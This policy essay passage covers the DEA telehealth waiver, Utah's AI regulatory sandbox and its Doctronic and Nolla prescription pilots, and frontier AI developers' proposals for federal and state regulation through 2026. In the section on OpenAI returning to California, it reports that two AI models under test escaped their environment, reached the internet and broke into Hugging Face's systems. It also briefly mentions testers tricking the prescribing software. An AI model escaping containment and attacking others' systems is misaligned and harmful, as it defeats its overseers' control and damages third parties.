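In March 2020 the DEA used the emergency exception to let doctors prescribe controlled drugs without an in-person visit. The emergency ended in May 2023, but the agency has extended the waiver four times, most recently until 31 December 2026, almost seven years after it began. It has done so mainly because millions of patients had started treatment remotely, and ending the waiver abruptly could have cut some of them off from care. The waiver never removed the need for a licence in the patient's state.

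Two companies that grew quickly under the waiver came under criminal investigation. Cerebral, a mental health company that started in 2020, was valued at $4.8 billion within two years. In November 2024 it agreed to pay more than $3.65 million to avoid prosecution over business practices that encouraged clinicians to prescribe stimulants improperly. Prosecutors said it had pushed for more stimulant prescriptions partly to keep patients subscribing.

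Done, a telehealth company that specialised in ADHD, based clinicians' pay on how many patients had prescriptions, paid nothing for follow-up care, and set up automatic monthly refill requests. In November 2025 a jury in San Francisco convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, of conspiring to distribute controlled drugs. Prosecutors said the scheme supplied more than 40 million pills and brought in over $100 million.

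The patient-location rule required these clinicians to hold licences in their patients' states, but it did not prevent the abuse. A medical board can discipline an individual doctor for a bad prescription, but the pressure came from companies that no medical board had licensed. Federal prosecutors intervened years after the companies had begun to grow.

The two cases are weak evidence about remote prescribing as a whole, because prosecutors choose the worst conduct. The same waiver made it easier to start buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. Christopher Jones and colleagues reported in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2023 that Medicare patients who received addiction care by telehealth during the pandemic were less likely to die of an overdose. Patients who manage to get telehealth may differ from those who don't, but the finding is a reason not to judge the waiver by Done alone.

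### Utah's power to set aside its own rules

A state can still change what its own law requires. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax state rules for one company while that company tests an AI product, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. The head of the agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement. The first term lasts at most 12 months. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) allows two one-year extensions, where the earlier law allowed one. The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, so on paper this is one of the weakest early licences a company could hold.

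Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, approached Utah with a plan for software that renews prescriptions. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company picked Utah partly for having the "most mature AI sandbox", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctronic and the state signed an agreement in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026.

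Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state will not treat the software's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice, and it relaxes some telehealth duties, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. The state also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the software handled. That promise is hard to reconcile with the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, where it assures patients that the licensing standards for the professionals responsible are "untouched". Patients can still sue, and federal law and privacy law still apply.

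The relief also applies only in Utah. Doctronic has doctors in all 50 states for its video visits, but for an AI renewal both the patient and the pharmacy must be in Utah, according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*.

### How the Doctronic pilot works and what it has found

The software checks the patient's identity and looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, allergies, new conditions and other medicines, and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew only drugs on a list of about 190 for long-term conditions, and it can't start a new drug or change a dose. The list excludes controlled drugs, so the Ryan Haight Act doesn't apply to the pilot.

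In the pilot's first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon afterwards, and in the third, doctors check a random sample. Doctronic could originally move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 within each group of medicines. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase.

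Fierce Healthcare gives the results of the first five months:

| Software's decision | Share of requests | View of the reviewing doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | The first doctor agreed in 91% of cases; the first or second did in 97% |
| Don't renew, refer to a doctor | 28% | Agreed in 69% of cases; thought it overcautious in 31% |

The 91 per cent figure is more informative than the 97. The second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had wanted more information, so this second review could only raise the agreement rate. Doctronic's own doctors judged each case on the information the software had gathered, so they could not easily notice a symptom it had failed to ask about. The state has since begun an independent review.

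Utah set a higher threshold for its second refill pilot, with the psychiatric company Legion Health. Doctors must agree with more than 98 per cent of the first 250 decisions, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's first-reviewer agreement rate would fall below that, although the two pilots may not count agreement the same way.

About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but outside testers had found potential weaknesses when users tried to trick the software. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also acknowledges that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet. The company's best-known study, which its own staff helped write, covered urgent-care visits, not refills. The software and human clinicians chose the same main diagnosis in 81 per cent of the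 study's 500 cases.

### Objections from doctors

Doctronic chose not only Utah but also an office within the state. Utah's AI office and professional licensing division signed the agreement, and the medical board learned of it only after the service was live. On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, arguing that each refill is a chance to adjust a dose or catch a new drug interaction. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the request.

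The state refused the board's request the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors were still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They also complained that the board had drafted its letter outside a public meeting.

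National medical groups sided with the board. The American College of Physicians opposed letting software approve renewals without a doctor's review at the time, and the American Medical Association warned that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". The board's chairman, Alan Smith, pointed to the blood thinners on Doctronic's list, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy answers such worries by comparing the software with ordinary practice, which is often hurried. Pharmacists in most states can already extend a prescription using only the pharmacy's records, and busy clinics approve refills in batches. But the office concedes that missing records matter most in the care of long-term conditions, which is what Doctronic handles. It recommends encouraging patients to share their health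 records but not requiring it, partly because about 22 per cent of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider.

The objections changed the pilot. The state removed two drugs from the list, and the memorandum called for blood tests and regular doctor's visits for patients on certain blood thinners. The state also told Doctronic to delete from its terms of service a claim that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a cap on damages that could be as low as $200. The medical board now has a working group that reviews new proposals. The sandbox's public agreements and monthly reports arguably made these corrections possible, but the state found the malpractice disclaimer about four months after patients started using the service, and the board could have raised its concerns about blood thinners before launch if anyone had asked.

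### Nolla Health and first prescriptions

The next pilot gave software a larger role. Since October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has been able to diagnose acne in Utah adults and issue a first prescription without an office visit. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The software chooses from a short list of creams and gels, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne.

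| Stage | Patients | Check by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approval of every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Review of every prescription afterwards |
| 3 | Beyond that | Review of a sample |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly samples in the third stage, but the state's published safeguards require a monthly sample of at least 10 per cent. Lund's *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (2026) reports that, to move up a stage, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

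The first stage can catch common mistakes but not rare ones. If a serious reaction affected one patient in 200, the chance of seeing none would be about 61 per cent among the first 100 patients and about 8 per cent among 500. It is sensible to accept that uncertainty for acne creams, since serious reactions are rare and most of the harm is reversible. The same thresholds would be much less reassuring for heart medicines. Nolla's chief medical adviser is also one of the doctors overseeing the pilot, so the agreement rate needs an outside check here too.

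### The federal regulator's position

Utah can't waive federal law, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. An article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, quoted by the consumer group Public Citizen, argues that the chatbot "should probably be considered a device". The text of the law seems to support that view. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, but only if the professional can independently review the reasons for its advice. Software that sends a prescription renewal to a pharmacy by itself would be hard to fit into that exemption.

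Federal law also allows only licensed practitioners to prescribe. Utah responds by putting a licensed doctor's name on every prescription, although the doctor may never see the case in the later phases.

The FDA has not tested either point. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that the agency told reporters it had not authorised any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought its permission. The pilots therefore depend on the FDA's continued inaction. Kalshi's position is a little more secure because the CFTC has written rules in its favour that new leadership would have to repeal, whereas a new FDA commissioner would need only to send a warning letter.

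### Whether other states have followed

Arizona, Texas and Wyoming have programmes that can relax rules for AI companies, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many such bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. The institute's health policy director attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' economic fears. The same argument was central to Teladoc's case in Texas.

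Utah has moved fastest. The AI office's slides for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, mention about 40 new pilot proposals and several possible models for permanent rules. In one model, an AI system would earn something like a doctor's licence through FDA-evaluated training and a supervised "digital residency". Doctronic has held talks with regulators in Arizona, but its Utah agreement does not apply there. Arizona would have to set aside its own rules before the software could renew a prescription in Phoenix.

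## The regulators AI developers have asked for

Doctronic needed Utah's permission because its software does something that state law reserves for doctors. No American law requires a company to get a licence before it trains a general-purpose AI model or offers one to the public. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable of these models, have therefore been asking for a new regulator and suggesting what powers it should have. They have got little of what they asked for.

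| Date | Who asked whom | Request | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI, US Senate | A federal agency to license the most capable models | No agency |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic, US AI Safety Institute | Government testing before release | Voluntary agreements |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, California | State compliance for any developer with a federal agreement or a signature on an EU code | A narrow option for incident reports |
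| June 2026 | OpenAI, Congress | A federal law based on state laws, which it would then displace | Not enacted |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Congress | Independent testing and a way to block dangerous models | Not enacted |
| July 2026 | Head of Google DeepMind, US government | An industry-funded standards body | Treasury worked on a version, Trump spoke out against regulation |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, California | Rules for models still in training | Request came days before the session ended |
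| October 2026 | Anthropic, Congress | A draft bill, circulated privately | Leaked, and Anthropic promised to revise it |

### From a licence to a testing agreement

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the earliest request, which was also one of the strictest. On 16 May 2023 he asked a US Senate subcommittee for a federal agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* places OpenAI's early support for licensing in a period when governments were much keener on AI safety rules than the US government is now.

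Critics suspected that OpenAI wanted licensing to protect its head start from rivals. Later that month, OpenAI partly answered them by proposing to exempt less capable models, including open-source ones. IBM's representative at the hearing thought existing agencies could regulate AI. Congress created no agency, and OpenAI soon asked for much less regulation.

On 29 August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, test their new models before release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. GZERO Media (2024) reports that Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a libertarian think tank, criticised the secrecy of the agreements. Outsiders did not know how much access the government would get, or whether it could ask a company to delay a model.

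The timing of the federal agreements probably mattered, because a day earlier California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for some models before release. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic thought it would probably do more good than harm. Altman welcomed the federal agreement, writing that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level". The economist Brian Albrecht called the agreements "a very standard response to expected regulation". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 the next month.

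The agreements brought in outside testers before any law required it, which is what defenders of early licensing hope for. But the institute had no legal power to stop a release, and the agreements did not override anyone else's rules. A year later OpenAI asked California to let such an agreement replace state requirements.

### OpenAI's letter to California

By August 2025 the legislature was considering SB 53, a milder successor to the vetoed bill. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter that OpenAI's head of global affairs sent to Newsom on 11 August, asked California to consider a frontier developer compliant with state requirements if it had either

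- signed a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or
- entered into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency such as CAISI.

OpenAI already worked with CAISI and had announced that it would sign the EU code, so it would have complied with California's law as soon as the law took effect, without doing anything more.

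Lehane's proposal was an unusually generous form of deemed compliance. It would have rewarded a developer for signing, regardless of what the tests found or whether the developer kept its promises.

Lehane's best argument was that testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon can require classified information and national security expertise, which federal agencies have and states lack. He also argued that inconsistent state rules would hold back American companies while Chinese ones ignored them, and that small developers could not afford duplicate paperwork. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned of a patchwork of state rules, citing about 1,000 bills in state legislatures that year. In return for California's agreement, OpenAI offered only to consider being the first company to sign up to a "California Approach".

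The most detailed reply, *The Safe Harbor Trap* by the pseudonymous Substack writer nomadsvagabonds, distinguished harmonisation from substitution. Two governments harmonise their rules when they agree on definitions and forms but each keeps its power to enforce. Under substitution, one gives up that power, as OpenAI wanted California to do. The EU code left publication largely optional, whereas SB 53 would make it compulsory. CAISI's tests focused on national security, and their results did not have to be made public. California also could not enforce a private agreement between a company and a federal agency.

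The critic conceded that a state should not run its own tests with classified material, and that a strong federal law would be better than a patchwork of state laws. But California could still require companies to publish their safety plans, report accidents and protect whistleblowers. The argument about small companies was also much weaker by then, because lawmakers had raised the threshold for SB 53's main duties from $100 million to $500 million in annual revenue and removed compulsory outside audits.

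The critic was right on the main point, because nothing OpenAI offered would have given California the information that SB 53 was meant to produce. The reply is slightly unfair to the EU code, since the AI Act behind it is binding and the European Commission enforces it, but that would not help a Californian official who wanted to see a report.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, includes a much narrower version of OpenAI's idea. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on reporting serious incidents that is at least as strict as California's own rules. A developer can then tell the office that it will follow the federal rules instead, and California will treat it as compliant on incident reporting for as long as it does. If it breaks the federal rules, it also breaks California law. It must still publish its safety framework.

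SB 53 also gives way where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. This could protect a company from contradictory orders, but not from state requirements that go beyond the contract. Although California would not let a federal agreement displace its law more broadly, it barred cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic AI risk, as other states had overruled local drone bans.

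### The three state laws and their enforcers

SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the state must review the law every year.

New York divides the regulation of large AI developers between its financial regulator and its attorney general. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version, S 8828, on 27 March 2026. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026), the amended act puts large developers under the oversight of the Department of Financial Services, the agency that created the BitLicense. Hochul announced in December that the state attorney general can sue developers that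 fail to file required reports or make false statements.

A financial regulator is a plausible choice because the department has long experience examining companies and handling confidential filings. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that the state could pass developers' safety reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. States could then find out what a company had reported elsewhere without depending on its choice of regulator.

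Fortune (2026) reported in June that Illinois's SB 315, then awaiting Governor JB Pritzker's decision, followed the California and New York laws but would also require developers to hire an independent auditor to check whether they complied with their own policies.

None of the three laws requires a company to get approval before releasing a model. Developers also cannot choose among them, because each state's rules apply to large developers wherever they are based. A developer that dislikes all three has to persuade Congress to override them.

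### Washington's attempts to displace state laws

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax bill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the freeze in a *New York Times* essay on 5 June. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he wanted a federal transparency rule instead. Under his plan, states could meanwhile pass narrow disclosure laws that would defer to a later federal standard, so he too accepted that federal law should eventually replace state law on disclosure. The Senate removed the freeze by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

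In November Trump demanded "one Federal Standard", and Republicans in Congress tried unsuccessfully to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. A draft executive order leaked the same month. According to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, it called SB 53 "complex and burdensome" and told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to start work on a disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws.

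Trump's December order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, after two failed attempts at legislation, the White House released a policy framework for Congress (Hayden, 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*).

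The administration had more success against a single state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, sponsored a frontier AI bill in 2026, but it died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then defeated a sitting senator and will join the state Senate.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, blamed Anthropic for the state laws. In an October 2025 post, quoted in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025), he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic had publicly supported SB 53, and large companies can handle paperwork more easily than small ones. But SB 53's main duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the law does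 little to protect Anthropic from start-ups. Sacks's charge would fit the 2023 licensing proposal better, since a licensing requirement can keep a rival out of the market altogether.

### Two proposals in June 2026

OpenAI published a full plan for federal AI regulation on 2 June 2026. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, hire auditors every year and submit models to CAISI before release. OpenAI called the plan "reverse federalism", arguing that the states had worked out a common approach and that Congress should now adopt it nationwide and preempt state laws on the same risks. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) reproduces the plan and critiques each provision.

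OpenAI was now asking for much more regulation than in 2025, when a signature would have been enough. CAISI would still have little control over developers. It could not block a model, and if it missed the deadline for its evaluation, the company could release the model. Khan points out that the strength of the requirement would then depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish on time.

Khan's most important criticism is that state laws could be gone before the federal regime works. Congress can preempt them in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop the tests, definitions and auditors that the plan relies on. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of better AI, and OpenAI proposed that CAISI develop its methods with the companies it would measure. Khan also thinks that with only about five frontier developers, the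 government might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new industry of private auditors.

Two days after OpenAI's plan appeared, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the preemption clause focused on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the clause could displace all three state frontier AI laws. The draft would also have given CAISI a permanent statutory basis.

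Under the draft's sunset clause, states would have regained their powers after three years unless Congress acted again. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

Anthropic took a different position on state law. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported on 10 June that the company wanted Congress to leave state rules alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) added that even then federal law should preempt state law only for functions that Congress had expressly taken over, and that courts should resolve doubts in favour of the states. It also said that following the federal rules should not give a company a safe harbour, meaning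 automatic protection from liability under state law. OpenAI had requested something close to a safe harbour from California ten months earlier.

### A FINRA for AI

Events that month gave developers a reason to want a more predictable regulator. US export controls barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies complained that the government's actions were out of proportion to the safety problems it had found.

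On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund FINRA, a self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces their rules under the supervision of the SEC. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit their models for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, and a board of independent technical experts would review them. The AI industry would fund the body, which would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to develop tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

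Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, under which the new body would report to the SEC. According to the report, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Trump had not yet reviewed the Treasury's plan, and Hassabis had won praise from Altman, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI. Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, opposed the general idea. He argued that America was "tying itself in knots" by pushing for government approval of models while China caught up.

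Rival AI companies had good reasons to agree on this plan. They would help set the standards, the reviews would start as voluntary, and a fixed 30-day period is much easier to plan around than a sudden export order. The plan also had a public benefit, because reviews could begin without waiting for Congress. But the SEC, which knows how to oversee an industry-funded body, has no particular knowledge of biological weapons, so it would have depended heavily on experts the AI companies were paying. How the body could guard against that depends on its design, including who appoints its board.

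Trump ended the momentum, at least in public, when he posted on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, draws a lesson from the post that Trump probably did not intend. Gadinis writes that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A FINRA for AI would therefore be supervised by officials the president can fire, either at the SEC or, under the Treasury plan Gadinis describes, at the Treasury.

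Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, believes that Amodei, Altman and Musk all want rules but fear the regulator. That would explain why developers keep asking for federal oversight and then proposing limits on the overseer's powers. The fear is reasonable for a company whose best models the government has just restricted, but the same limits would also constrain a careful and impartial regulator.

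### OpenAI goes back to California

In late July two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's rules did not cover the incident, so OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. On 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose such attacks.

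OpenAI asked California on 21 August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined narrowly as conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. According to The Next Web, it was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law.

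OpenAI's position had changed considerably in a year, nationally as well as in California. Lehane now wanted a national law with compulsory safety standards and a way to pause development, and he expected Congress to take it up early in 2027. But OpenAI asked for the California amendment in the last days of the legislative session, when it might already have been too late to pass it, and did not say whether it would monitor its models in training if the amendment failed.

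Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, welcomed the request because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release. He was less impressed by OpenAI's account of its own record, since the company had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race while fighting "commonsense guardrails". Some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year before.

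### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had a stronger record of supporting regulation, so people who had relied on its public proposal were surprised by the confidential draft bill it had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft differs from the June framework on nearly every question that affects the regulator's strength.

| Question | Public framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
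|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate a model? | Evaluators who meet published standards, possibly with a licence | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who pays them? | Preferably the government or a pooled fund | The developer may, if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| Who can block a model? | Several options, from an agency acting directly to a lawsuit | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
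| What must the government show? | For example, that an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe | A foreseeable and imminent risk above a fixed threshold |
| Can the rules change without Congress? | Yes, through yearly reviews and perhaps rulemaking | Not the standards for evaluators or for safe models |

Outside evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks, because they would need no licence and developers could choose among them. Anthropic had described this danger in June as "evaluator shopping" and suggested that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. American bank supervisors, who were public officials, gave better grades to banks that had just switched to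 them. A private evaluator that needs a developer's next contract has at least as much reason to be lenient.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, a model could be blocked only if it posed a risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that these figures match California's. But California uses them to decide which risks a developer must plan for and report, and it requires a risk to be foreseeable and material, as did Anthropic's June framework. The draft replaced "material" with "imminent", which is much harder to prove.

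Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a one in ten chance that criminals will use a new model within a year for an attack that costs $5 billion. The expected loss is $500 million. Delaying the model until the developer fixes the problem would cost the developer and its customers $300 million. With these invented figures, the delay is worth it, but a one in ten chance spread over a year may well not count as imminent, in which case the model would go on sale.

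In court, the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the judge would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. That criticism is slightly too strong, because the government would have to prove a grave risk to the public before the judge reached this step. The lack of deference matters more, because a federal judge with no technical staff would have to decide afresh whether a model could help to make a pathogen.

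**State laws.** The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which covers most of what the laws of California, New York and Illinois do. State child-safety and civil-rights laws would remain in force. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Among federal agencies and officials, only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend one.

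This last provision is closest to the older cases. Anthropic would have had a single regulator that could not act alone, and the statute would have kept every other authority out. Calvin thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law. One argument for the provision is that, without it, an administration that wanted to punish a developer could do so through whichever agency was most willing. The June export controls, which did not need a judge's approval, are an example. But the draft would equally restrict a government with good evidence and no grudge. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone.

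The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI might become able to improve itself without human help within a year. That forecast is hard to reconcile with a law that only Congress could adjust. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than its main rival on company security, models that escape containment, and the risks of automating AI research.

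Anthropic at first defended the draft. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a spokesperson calling its contents "sensible policies". After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough", promised to rewrite it, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Judging by its June framework, Anthropic already knew how to write a narrower preemption clause. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that the episode had put the company on the defensive.

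### The federal bills and stronger state laws

The rival bill was the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that they built it from the frontier-safety provisions of their 269-page June draft and found four cosponsors from both parties. The bill would require evaluators to meet standards and hold a licence. Its supporters included Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI. He said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules would not work. The July version would still displace state laws on frontier AI, in much the same way as Anthropic's draft.

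That had changed by early December. The newsletter Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), compared three proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much else they demand:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
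- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

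Each of these bills would set a floor, while OpenAI's June plan and Anthropic's October draft would set a ceiling on the subjects they cover. Under a floor, developers could face higher costs than under state laws alone, like the firm in the invented example, because they would have to satisfy a new federal regulator as well as New York's financial regulator. But the public would avoid the gap Khan described, since state laws would stay in force while the federal regulator became established.

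Altman's 2023 proposal is closest to the MONITOR Act, because both would make a developer get federal permission for its most capable models. OpenAI's later requests all relied on an evaluator that could not refuse permission. None of the three bills is law, and Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 while Trump remains president. Amodei published five principles for AI legislation on 30 November and warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

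## When an early choice of regulator lasted, and whether AI developers could repeat it

Frontier AI developers have been asking for new oversight since 2023, but none holds a licence that prevents another authority from regulating it. Firms in other industries have had more success in securing this kind of protection.

| Case | Choice the firm had | What the permission displaced, and how | How long it held | How users fared |
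|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countrywide, thrift charter | National, thrift or state charter | Supervision by the OCC and the Federal Reserve, by a change of charter | 16 months, until Bank of America bought the company | Hard to separate from loans it had already made |
| Anchorage, national trust charter | State or federal charter | Some state law, by preemption | Since January 2021; small banks are suing over such charters | The OCC ordered better money-laundering controls |
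| FTX, Bahamian registration | Several countries | Very little | Almost 14 months; the regulator suspended it as FTX collapsed | Billions missing; most customers later due the 2022 dollar value |
| OKX, Crypto.com and Gemini, Maltese authorisation | Any EU country | Checks by other EU regulators, by passport | Since 2025; the EU may move the largest firms to ESMA | Too early to judge |
| Kalshi, federal exchange licence | One federal regulator, or a licence in each state | State gambling law, by disputed preemption | Sports contracts since January 2025; lost in three of four appeals courts | Federal supervision, without state gambling safeguards |
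| UPS and Wing, drone certificates | Only the FAA | The FAA's own aeroplane rules, by exemption | Since 2019; a general rule may replace the exemptions | Service grew in steps; neighbours live with the noise |
| Teladoc, Texas | Only the state medical board | The board's in-person rule, by a court order and then a new state law | Since 2017 | Cheaper consultations |
| Doctronic, Utah sandbox | Any state with a similar programme | Some of Utah's own rules, by waiver | Since January 2026; Utah can end it at any time | No serious incidents reported in the first three months |

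Of the eight arrangements, only Countrywide's and FTX's have ended, and both companies were failing at the time. No court has struck down any of the eight in a final ruling. But three of the six that survive are less than two years old, so nobody yet knows how long those three will last.

UPS, Wing and Doctronic got relief only from their own regulator's rules. Cities resist drones and doctors resist Doctronic, but neither dispute is about one government taking over another's powers. Kalshi and the exchanges in Malta each rely on one licence to limit what many other regulators can do, and those regulators have fought back much harder. A licence seems easiest to keep when it doesn't limit other regulators. AI developers have been asking for the more contested kind of licence, since OpenAI's June plan and Anthropic's October draft would both override state laws.

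### Five conditions, tested against the cases

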